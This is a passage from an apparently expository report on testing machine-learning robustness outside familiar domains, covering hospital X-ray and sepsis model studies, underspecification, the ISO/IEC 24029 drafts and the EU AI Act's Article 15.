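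They also explain why the size of a drop can mislead. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to detect, whatever the model trained on. A fairer comparison uses a second model that has trained on data from the new region, and scores both models on the same images from that region. The drop then splits into two parts:

home score − away score = (home score − local score) + (local score − away score)

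The local score is what a model trained in the new place scores there. The first bracket measures how much harder the new place is, and the second measures how much of the score is lost by training elsewhere.

The pneumonia results from Zech and colleagues can be split in this way. Their Mount Sinai classifier scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH, where a classifier trained on NIH data scored 0.750. Of the 0.085 drop, 0.052 is thus because the NIH data were harder and 0.033 because they were unfamiliar to the classifier. The split is rough because the two training sets differed in size and in how many pneumonia cases they contained, but it suggests that retraining on local data would have recovered less than half of the loss. Anyone writing a test that limits the drop, including the performance-drop test in ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, needs to specify which of these quantities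 it limits.

A model's score can also rise on an unfamiliar domain. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) took a classifier trained on NIH X-rays and tested it on Spanish ones. Its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for pneumonia but fell from 0.73 to 0.60 for infiltration, another finding that radiologists report on chest X-rays. The researchers noted that people disputed the labels, so part of the change may come from differences in what doctors meant by them.

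Artificial corruptions are a poor substitute for shifts like these. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten algorithms that try to predict how well models will do on new data. Many worked well on ordinary images with added corruptions, which most earlier studies had used. They generally worked less well as the images became more varied in style, although almost all handled changes of background.

### A sepsis model in hospital use

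Hospitals also buy models that have never been independently tested. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63.

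At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. A hospital can adjust the threshold to suit its patients, trading missed cases against false alarms, but this doesn't change the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold.

Sepsis has several definitions, so the developer's figures and the Michigan figure may not measure exactly the same thing. The Michigan figure also comes from a single centre, and the model may have done better elsewhere. But a buyer at Michigan who relied on the developer's range would have expected a much more useful product.

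### Does a good home score predict a good score elsewhere?

Independent tests are expensive, so it would help if the home score could stand in for them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often comes close. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay almost on a straight line:

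Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The numbers a and b depend on the shift. For satellite images from later years, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation between models. Models typically lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the models that were more accurate on familiar data were still the more accurate ones.

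This helps a buyer choose between models more than it helps predict a score at an untested hospital, since drawing the line requires labelled data from that hospital. It also failed for one of the hospital data sets. Among models that were right for 95% of tissue images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, later showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate elsewhere.

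Even where the line holds overall, such a reversal can occur within a large part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell normal images from abnormal ones, and tested them on a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between home accuracy and outside accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a subset with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which it was −0.60. The other 23% must therefore have produced the positive correlation overall. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or with an enlarged heart area.

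Because an algorithm that searches 71,433 images for a bad result might be expected to find one, the researchers checked the subset on models that had played no part in the search. They also found that randomly chosen subsets did not show the reversal. But they tested the new models on the same images, so it is less certain that a hospital could recognise such patients beforehand. When the researchers looked for a correlation of −0.3, the subset ranged from 75% of the chest X-rays to 6% of a collection of pictures in different styles. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.3 does not support so strong a statement, because it leaves many models in their old order.

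Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the straight line is a reason to doubt the tests. Shortcuts like the one Zech and colleagues found raise home scores and lower outside ones, so if better home scores always go with better outside scores, the test data probably contain no shift that would expose a shortcut. They derived conditions under which a shift would expose one and found that most leading data sets appear not to meet them.

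Two models can also score equally well on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data because of training details that the developer didn't deliberately choose. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good results on familiar data. A large network has so many adjustable numbers that very different combinations can fit the same data. The random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training, may determine which model the developer gets. The researchers changed such arbitrary details in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In each field, they found models that performed equally well on the usual test but differed on other tests.

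More recent work supports this. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Over three runs of one model, accuracy was 94.3% on familiar data, with a spread of 1.3 points, and 68.8% on a set of science questions, with a spread of 13.3 points. They gave the model only 128 examples per run, which may have exaggerated the variation. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another once they take seeds into account.

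The differences may not show up in accuracy. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, had AI agents build medical prediction models and checked whether the predicted risks matched how often patients had the outcome. Two models for the same diabetes task ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.670 and 0.671, but the average gap between predicted and actual risk was 0.6 percentage points for one and 15.4 for the other. A doctor who read the output of the model with the larger gap as a probability could be badly misled.

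### Why passing at some hospitals does not guarantee the next

Suppose a classifier has been right for 90% of patients at each of four hospitals. It could still be wrong for every patient at a fifth hospital if they all resemble the 10% it got wrong. Testing at more hospitals does not remove the problem if those hospitals share whatever the classifier depends on. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. It could have passed tests at any number of clinics where doctors use ink, and those results would have provided very little evidence about how it would perform at a clinic where they don't.

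There are theorems that limit the damage, but they need the two domains to be close. A typical one states:

|accuracy at A − accuracy at E| ≤ d(P_A, P_E)

Here d can be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any single event's probabilities at the two hospitals. If A and E are nearly identical, d is close to 0 and the accuracies must be close too. But Zech and colleagues' network could almost always distinguish Mount Sinai's images from the NIH's. The probability that it attributes an image to Mount Sinai is therefore near 1 for Mount Sinai's images and near 0 for the NIH's, so d is close to 1. The theorem is still true, but it is no use to the buyer because it allows accuracy to fall from 100% to almost 0%.

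Even if such hospitals are contrived, as a defender of testing could say, success on one unfamiliar test set can't generally be presumed to carry over to the next. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a model that copes with several new domains has probably learnt something general. One of their models scored 96.1% on familiar sentence pairs and 86.0% on an unfamiliar set, but 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. They then scored each model at many points during training, subtracted the score predicted from its performance on familiar data, and checked whether the remainders on different test sets rose and fell together. The remainders did so for some pairs of test sets but moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could behave differently for another model. The models were small and old by 2026 standards and did only one task, so current models may be more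 consistent.

Tests designed to detect shortcuts give similarly conflicting results. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the methods that do best on one test do poorly on another. They advise practitioners to rely on the test most similar to their own problem. This is sensible, but practitioners then have to assume that the similarity they can see is the one that matters.

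### What a sample of hospitals can support

Tests on unfamiliar domains guarantee nothing without assumptions, but in some cases a reasonable assumption is available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that selecting models by leaving out one domain at a time assumes that all the domains, old and new, come from a common distribution over domains. If the domains are hospitals, a tester can make this true by drawing them at random from a list. Ordinary statistics then apply to hospitals as they do to patients.

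Let p be the share of hospitals on the list where the classifier would fail some agreed threshold. If the list is long, the chance that n randomly chosen hospitals all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose they do all pass. The tester can then reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With three hospitals, the limit is 63%, so a system could pass at all three and still fail at most of the hospitals on the list. With ten, the limit is 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. These figures assume the tester measures each hospital's result without error. The limits would be higher if some hospitals contributed as few pneumonia cases as Indiana did.

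The number of domains therefore matters as well as the number of patients. The tissue-slide data in WILDS contain 455,954 images but come from only five hospitals. The wildlife data contain fewer than half as many images but come from 323 cameras, which Koh and colleagues divided at random between training and testing. WILDS thus provides much better evidence about how a model will perform on a new camera than about how one will perform at a new hospital.

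Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call all such assumptions untestable. This seems too strong for random sampling, which a tester carries out and an auditor can check. But nobody can check in advance whether the hospitals will stay as they were. A new scanner, a new disease or a change in how doctors record diagnoses could take a hospital outside the population that the tester sampled. Hospitals that agree to share data may also differ from those that refuse, and then the sample represents only those that agree. The claim therefore covers only the listed hospitals during the period of the test, and even there it allows for a share of failures.

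### What a standard could ask for

A committee could turn most of this into requirements without first settling what robustness is. It could require the supplier to name the population of domains that the claim covers and to state how the tester chose the sample. "Tested at five external hospitals" is much weaker evidence if the supplier picked the hospitals. The tester or another party could withhold the test data until the supplier has fixed the version for sale, and the supplier could disclose what it knows about earlier stages of training.

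The underspecification results support testing that exact version. A classifier retrained on the same data with a new seed may get the same score at its home hospital but a different one at the next, so a certificate for the old version would not be good evidence about the new one. The report could give the score for each hospital, with the worst clearly visible, and for groups of patients within hospitals, since a hospital-wide average can hide the kind of reversal found in the chest X-rays. Where local data allow it, a comparison with a locally trained classifier would show how much of a drop comes from the move.

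The choice of measures needs particular care because developers, and the AI agents that increasingly do their work, optimise the measures they are told to. When Zhou and colleagues told their agents to maximise AUC on the diabetes task, the average gap between predicted and actual risk was 17.2 percentage points. When they added that gap to the stated objective, it fell to 1.6 points and the AUC hardly changed. A standard that named both measures might bring a similar improvement with little effort, at least from developers who had overlooked the second one.

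Sampling enough domains would cost much more. Few suppliers could obtain diagnosed images from 59 randomly chosen hospitals, and requiring this might keep useful products off the market. A committee could instead let suppliers test at fewer hospitals if they publish the weaker claim that the smaller sample supports. A supplier whose classifier passed at all ten hospitals in a random sample would have to tell buyers that the classifier might still fail at up to 26% of the hospitals on the list.

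## What do the international standards tell a tester to do?

The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029, SC 42's series on neural networks, are the international documents that deal most directly with testing robustness. Part 1 surveys methods, Part 2 covers mathematical proof, and the draft of Part 3 covers statistical tests, including tests on domains outside the intended one. Few other standards address the subject as directly. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) listed 886 standards from five committees for an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical equipment, and chose only Parts 1 and 2 for close study. They screened the list by title first, so they may have missed relevant standards with uninformative names.

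### Part 1: a survey of methods

In Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021) sorts methods into three groups. With statistical methods, a tester scores the system on data sets and measures how the score changes with conditions. With formal methods, the tester proves that some property holds for every input in a region. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, and another tester may not get the same result. For the pneumonia classifier, a statistical test might compare its AUC at two hospitals, and a formal one might prove that slightly brightening a particular X-ray cannot change the answer. In an empirical test, radiologists at the second hospital might use the classifier for a month and judge whether it was good enough. According to the committee, none of these methods currently assesses robustness as a whole, so testers usually combine them.

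Part 1 also describes a six-step workflow. The tester states the goals and metrics, plans the tests in a written protocol, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets it, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the tester returns to an earlier step and may "modify or add metrics". Changing a metric is sometimes justified, since a failed test can reveal that it was a poor choice, but the workflow also allows a tester to keep changing it until the system passes.

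The committee's example of a badly stated goal is that a network must be robust to inputs unlike those it was trained on. A network could meet this goal fully or not at all, depending on the inputs. The improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and refers to a list of metrics. It still sets no limit and gives no way to measure how unlike the training data an input is, so two testers could easily reach different verdicts on the same network.

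### Part 2: proof over a region

Testing cannot cover every input. A colour image of n pixels, with 256 levels for each of its three colours, can take 256³ⁿ forms. For a 100 by 100 image, that number has more than 72,000 digits. A proof, however, can cover a whole region of such images at once.

Under ISO/IEC's Part 2, the tester writes the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method to check it. The requirement might be that a network which recognises a car in a photograph must still do so when the photograph is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

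A tiny invented network shows how a check can end in a proof or inconclusively. Its input is two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each with a brightness of 0.5, and the tester lets each vary between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

score = h₁ − h₂

and answers "car" if the score is above 0.05. In abstract interpretation, one of the methods in Part 2, the tester passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The score therefore cannot be lower than 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, which proves that the answer is "car" for every allowed image. If the network instead required a score above 0.3, the same calculation would be inconclusive, even though the score is in fact always 0.5. The ranges have lost the information that h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together.

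A solver can avoid this loss by handling the equations exactly, but that can take an enormous amount of computation. Each "max" is either zero or positive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but large networks remain difficult, and the committee acknowledges that formal methods can scale poorly.

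Most proofs are also local, meaning they cover the neighbourhood of one test image and need repeating for the next. Global proofs cover all possible inputs. They are more practical where each input has a meaning, as in systems that keep aircraft from colliding, because the tester can state which values are valid. Single pixels have no such meaning, and nobody can write an equation that describes every X-ray the Indiana hospitals might produce, so a proof cannot guarantee that the classifier will work there.

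A complete proof of stability shows only that the system's answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. ISO/IEC notes in Part 1 that neither robustness nor stability guarantees the other.

The vocabulary in Part 2 also contradicts itself on sensitivity. ISO/IEC defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, but the note under the definition describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". The wording in the 2022 draft was correct, so this is presumably an editing error.

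### The status of Part 3

Work on ISO/IEC's Part 3 began in August 2023, and the draft is dated 8 December 2025. The British Standards Institution (BSI) issued an identical draft, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), for comment in February 2026. The vote on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 28 April. In September, the website StandICT still listed it as an enquiry draft, and no published edition had appeared. The committee may still change the text in response to comments.

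### Testing a German recogniser on Austrian speakers

The draft of Part 3 contains requirements, marked by the word "shall", and recommendations. ISO/IEC's recurring example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. The committee does not apply the whole procedure to this example, but the steps are clear enough for a reader to do so.

The supplier begins by describing the intended domain through its attributes. Part 2 gives the good example of a face-capture system, whose domain includes faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels and typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible. For the recogniser, the attributes might include the level of background noise, the type of microphone and the variety of German. The variety of German is hard to specify because speech does not change neatly at the national border. A speaker from southern Bavaria may sound more like someone from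 Salzburg than like someone from Hamburg.

Next, the supplier decides whether to assess in-domain or OOD robustness. English technical terms that have entered German count as in-domain because they are unusual but part of the language. For OOD robustness, the supplier can choose Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or try to cover every form of German spoken outside Germany. The committee wants users to know what would happen if they used the product in those places. Testing on Austrian speakers does not imply that the supplier recommends the product for them.

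Some methods also require the supplier to specify how the system should respond to a change. The draft offers four kinds of expected behaviour:

- Stability means that the output does not change. A recording with added hiss should produce the same transcript as the clean one.
- Sensitivity concerns how much the output or the system's confidence may vary. If a tester adds a positive phrase to a review, for example, a program that judges sentiment should not become much less confident that the review is positive.
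- Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output, and whether a person finds that acceptable. This could have exposed the pneumonia classifier's use of the metal token, but the committee warns that such judgements are subjective and hard to generalise from one input to another.
- Reachability concerns whether an agent, acting repeatedly in an environment, can end up in a given set of states. The draft restricts statistical tests of this to systems with a small enough range of outputs, because a sample of action sequences can miss the ones that lead to trouble.

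For the Austrian test, the supplier needs to measure whether each transcript is correct, which means obtaining correct transcripts to compare it with. Stability would be the wrong requirement, because an Austrian may say "Jänner" for January where a German says "Januar", and a good transcript should reflect that difference.

The tester then assembles the test data. For recording noise, these can be matched pairs of a clean recording and the same recording with noise. For Austrian German, the tester will usually need two sets of recordings, one from Germany and one from Austria. The draft requires the main difference between the sets to be the one under test. If the German recordings came from radio studios and the Austrian ones from mobile phones, the tester would learn little about dialect. The rule is sensible, but hospitals are harder to match than recordings because they differ in many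 ways at once, and a buyer may care about the combined effect.

The tester then chooses among five methods of measurement:

| Method | What the tester measures | Does the draft set a pass rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of score in changed conditions | Yes |
| Targeted test | Share of cases that fail after a specified change, such as a typo | Yes |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability that the system violates a stated property | Yes |
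| Separability | Smallest change likely to alter an answer | No, only for comparing models |
| Curvature | How sharply the surface formed by the outputs bends | No, only for comparing models |

Reliability engineering is useful when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million perturbations causes a failure, a tester sampling at random would have to try about three million without seeing one. The committee cites methods that search for such failures in stages and need far fewer samples.

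Under the same heading, the committee suggests using entropy, a measure of how spread out the system's predicted probabilities are, and treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. This is doubtful for unfamiliar domains. A recogniser choosing between two words has an entropy of 0.08 bits if it gives 99% probability to the wrong one and 0.97 bits if it gives 60% to the right one, so the wrong answer would be rated as more robust.

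Finally, the tester compares the result with a threshold. The draft requires the supplier to set this threshold before the assessment, preferably at the start of the project, and to justify it in writing. If the supplier doesn't set it at the start, it must do so during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". The supplier may therefore already know roughly how well the system performs when it chooses the threshold. That is reasonable where nobody knows what is achievable, but it also makes it easier to choose a threshold the system can comfortably meet.

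After the sale, the supplier must regularly collect data from actual use and test the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning, the supplier must test each update on both the old and the new data. If engineers move the network to different hardware, which may round its numbers differently, the draft recommends checking that it still meets the thresholds.

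### When the less accurate system passes

The performance-drop test is the simplest of the five and the one the committee considers especially useful for OOD robustness. Suppose a tester runs two recognisers on 1,000 sentences from German speakers and 1,000 from Austrian speakers, and counts the sentences each transcribes without error. The threshold is a drop of 3 percentage points. All of these scores are invented:

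| | German speakers | Austrian speakers | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 5 points | Fails |
| Model B | 80% | 79% | 1 point | Passes |

An Austrian customer would get 100 faulty transcripts per thousand from A and 210 from B. Yet under ISO/IEC's draft, the tester must consider B robust in this respect, while A misses the limit. Measuring the drop in relative terms would not necessarily help, because A's error rate doubles, from 5% to 10%, while B's rises by only a twentieth, from 20% to 21%.

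Accuracy is a separate quality, and a buyer who required 90% accuracy in Germany would have rejected B before anyone tested its robustness. But the pass rule does not include that requirement, so a certificate that reported only the drop test result would still favour the wrong product. The committee could prevent this by also requiring a minimum score in the new domain. With a minimum of 85% for Austrian speakers and a permitted drop of 6 points, A would pass and B would fail.

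The results are also less certain than the table suggests, because another 1,000 sentences from each country would give slightly different scores. For two separate test sets, the 95% margin of error on the drop is approximately

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. This gives 2.3 points for A and 3.5 for B. A's true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 7.3 points, and B's anywhere from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 4.5. Both ranges include the limit of 3, so the test has not clearly shown that A exceeds it or that B stays within it. If B's true drop were 4 points, it would still pass about 29% of the time. For a measured drop of 1 point to rule out a true drop of 3, the tester would need about 3,100 sentences from each country.

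Even these figures assume that the results for different sentences are independent. Suppose the 1,000 sentences from each country come from only 20 people, who read 50 each. A recogniser that works poorly on someone's voice will probably make mistakes in many of that person's sentences. If the correlation between results for the same speaker is 0.1, both margins grow by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 2.4, to 5.6 points for A and 8.6 for B. The tester would learn more from recording new speakers than more sentences by the same ones, just as a tester of X-ray classifiers needs more hospitals as well as more patients.

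Matched pairs are more efficient where they are available. Suppose the tester plays A the same 1,000 sentences clean and then with noise, and its score again falls from 95% to 90%. If the noise makes 60 correct transcripts wrong and 10 wrong ones correct, the margin of error is only 1.6 points, ignoring any similarity between sentences from the same speaker. The true drop is probably between 3.4 and 6.6 points, so the tester can conclude that A exceeds the limit.

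In Part 1, ISO/IEC calls for an appropriate statistical test before anyone decides whether a model is robust enough. Part 3 covers statistical methods, but its pass rule for performance drops omits this step. The tester compares the measured drop directly with the threshold, and the rule sets no minimum number of test cases. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the plausible range for the drop to fall below the threshold. Neither A nor B would pass that rule with 1,000 independent sentences from each country.

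### Where distribution shift belongs

The ISO/IEC draft is inconsistent about whether distribution shift belongs under in-domain or OOD robustness. Under its general definitions, a change in proportions is OOD, such as when 80% of a speech recogniser's speakers are men instead of the intended half. But the subclause "In-domain robustness assessment" also includes a paragraph on robustness to distribution shift. If the supplier trained the recogniser on equal numbers of men and women, the same example fits both descriptions.

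The two passages are compatible if "in-domain" and "OOD" describe how new data relate to the intended domain, while "distribution shift" describes how they relate to the training data. For example, a supplier might declare a recogniser suitable for equal numbers of men and women but train it on recordings that are 90% male. Ordinary data from the intended domain would then involve a distribution shift, and an in-domain test would be the right way to look for its effects.

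The draft does not consistently support this reading. The committee also counts "other real-world changes in the deployment environment" as distribution shift, and these could easily take a system outside its intended domain. The paragraph may be in the wrong place. Elsewhere the committee describes this subclause as covering both kinds of robustness, although its heading mentions only one. OOD robustness has no subclause of its own.

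The performance-drop test has a similar problem. Its pass rule uses the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain scores, but the accompanying examples include random noise and adversarial inputs, and the committee classes adversarial robustness as in-domain.

These labels matter because the supplier must document which kind of robustness it has assessed. Two suppliers could run the same test and report it under different labels, and a buyer might conclude that only one of the products had been tested outside its domain. The committee could avoid this by having suppliers state separately whether the test data lie inside the intended domain and how they differ from the training data.

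### What cross-validation can show

The ISO/IEC draft's use of cross-validation is harder to defend. Usually, a developer divides the data into, say, five parts, or folds, trains a network on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. According to the draft, scores that vary little across the folds suggest that the model is robust and generalises well.

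Similar scores across folds show that the training method does not depend heavily on which examples it receives. But if the developer assigns examples to folds at random, each fold contains roughly the same mixture, so the scores are little guide to performance in unfamiliar domains. If Zech and colleagues had pooled the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH and divided them at random, every fold would have contained images from both hospitals, and recognising the hospital would have helped their joint classifier every time. Its scores would presumably have stayed close to its home score of 0.931, with no sign of the 0.815 it scored in Indiana.

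Cross-validation can test domain generalisation if each fold is a different hospital, which is the leave-one-domain-out test. The draft does not include that version. Its "leave one out" method omits a single data point, and its stratified method gives every fold the same mix of classes, which removes one of the differences that a robustness test might need. In a simple split into training and test data, the test set may contain features absent from the training set. The committee lists this as a drawback, but a test of unfamiliar conditions is meant to include such features.

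In the draft, the committee also suggests that bootstrap resampling gives insight into robustness to changes in the data distribution. A developer creates new training sets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and looks at how much the resulting scores vary. This can show how much the results depend on which examples happened to be in the sample. But every resampled set comes from the same original data, so the method cannot add anything missing from that data, such as an accent that nobody recorded.

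Both techniques also involve training new networks, so they evaluate a training method more than the particular network a customer will receive. The committee recognises some of these limits, calling cross-validation a rough estimate and suggesting its use to compare algorithms by their average performance. That use is reasonable, but the advice would be clearer if the draft did not also present stable scores as evidence of robustness.

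### What the draft settles and what it leaves open

Despite these faults, the draft would improve on a bare claim that a product is robust. A supplier that followed it would have to name the intended domain, the conditions it tested, the data, the method and the limit, and justify the main choices. It would have to test perturbations separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. It would also have to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, which makes it harder to hide a weak result in an average. The verdict would apply only to the property tested, so a speech recogniser could pass for microphone noise and fail for Austrian German, and the documents would show both results.

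But the supplier makes most of the decisions that determine the verdict. ISO/IEC's draft lists no required perturbations, and the committee says an exhaustive list is impossible because the relevant conditions depend on the use. The draft tells suppliers to base their thresholds on the task, the domain, the context, the "existing body of knowledge" and good practice. If one supplier allows a drop of 3 points and another allows 6, Model A fails for the first and passes for the second, even though both could be following the draft correctly.

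A general standard could hardly do otherwise, since the right limit depends on the use. So a statement of conformity with Part 3 would mainly describe how the supplier tested its product. The buyer would still have to read the documents to find out how robust the product was, and in which conditions.

Some of the supporting guidance is also unfinished. For systems that process language, the draft refers testers to ISO/IEC 23282 for suitable metrics. That standard was still a committee draft in June 2026, according to ISO's list of SC 42 projects.

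The draft also lacks several safeguards that research on unfamiliar domains would support. It requires representative data for the intended domain, but the tester does not have to choose the outside domains at random. It recommends keeping the content of the test data independent of the training data as far as reasonably practical, but does not require anyone outside the company to hold the test data. The drop test also does not include a comparison with a system trained in the new domain, so any extra difficulty of the Austrian recordings would be counted as a lack of robustness.

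### The wider series on testing AI

SC 42 has a second series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119, which covers AI systems in general. Part 2, a technical specification published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series on testing ordinary software, to AI. The tester identifies what could go wrong with the system or its development and chooses tests to match. These include checks on the data and the model as well as the usual software tests. A supplier that expected Austrian callers could identify them as a risk this way, then use the 24029 series to design the test.

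Part 3 of the 42119 series will cover formal methods, simulation and forms of evaluation such as benchmarking, to complement testing. Voting on a final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) ended in September 2025, but the text went back to the committee the following month. A second final draft followed in February 2026.

The 2025 draft uses self-driving cars as an example of a changing domain. Developers have tested these cars on roads where most other vehicles have human drivers. As more self-driving cars appear, they will change the environment they all operate in, and a tester may not know beforehand what the right test result should be. The committee adds that consistent behaviour is not always desirable when the environment changes. For example, a car that drove exactly as before might no longer be safe.

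Two further parts will cover red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and systems that generate text from prompts. In June 2026, ISO listed both at an early stage, along with separate specifications for assessing the reliability and resilience of AI systems and for measuring their uncertainty. At that point, someone testing a chatbot could follow the series' general process for planning and documenting tests, but the part on judging the quality of the chatbot's answers was unfinished.

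## What does European law require, and where is the robustness standard?

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require companies to make high-risk AI systems robust. The European Commission has asked the European standards organisations to work out what that involves, and their experts have been drafting since at least 2024. But in August 2026 robustness became a separate new project, and in early December companies still had no European standard for it to follow.

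### What Article 15 requires

The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. One covers eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including employment and law enforcement. The other covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, so the pneumonia classifier would probably belong there. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

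Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces its five paragraphs in a guide to robustness. In summary:

1. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
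3. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its environment. Backups and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.
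5. Systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, for instance by tampering with training data or by using adversarial examples.

Paragraphs 1 and 4 don't obviously require the same amount of robustness. Suppose a backup classifier would cut a system's failures from 3% to 2.9% at twice the cost. The provider could argue that 3% is already an appropriate level, but a strict reading of "as resilient as possible" would require the backup. The Act contains no figure that would settle the argument.

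Article 15 also puts adversarial examples in its paragraph on cybersecurity, though most researchers and ISO/IEC treat them as a matter of robustness. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, has a separate draft for cybersecurity, prEN 18282. A provider could therefore follow a European standard on "robustness" that left out adversarial examples, a large part of what researchers mean by the word.

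It is less clear how Article 15 applies to unfamiliar domains, which it does not mention by name. If a classifier does worse at a second hospital, a lawyer could call that a failure to "perform consistently" or an inconsistency in the environment, but neither reading is certain. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, addresses the problem more directly. It refers to "unexpected situations" and suggests mechanisms that let a system stop safely when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves. Stopping safely in an unfamiliar domain is also a different goal from performing well there.

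### How Articles 40 and 41 would fill the gap

Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means an authority must start from the position that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains, a finished standard has this effect only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. If the annex for a robustness standard left out systems that keep learning, for example, following the standard would create no presumption about them. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then make its own case that its system is robust enough.

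Article 41, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write "common specifications" as a fallback if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Following these specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as following a standard, but they are harder to ignore because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

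The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked whether the Commission would use common specifications to replace deficient standards on AI. Common specifications could bypass a deadlocked committee, but they would help less with a scientific problem, since Commission officials would still have to decide which changes a system must withstand and how much performance it may lose.

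The Commission made its original request, M/593, in May 2023. A timeline from the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the first deadline. After the Act became law, the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the duties for high-risk systems were then due to begin.

M/593 covers ten subjects and lists robustness (the seventh) separately from accuracy (the sixth). Tamponi and colleagues point out that the request recognises a need for at least a range of technical options, which providers can assess in light of their system's purpose. In November 2025, they judged that the planned standards still focused on covering all sectors and did not yet offer that much detail.

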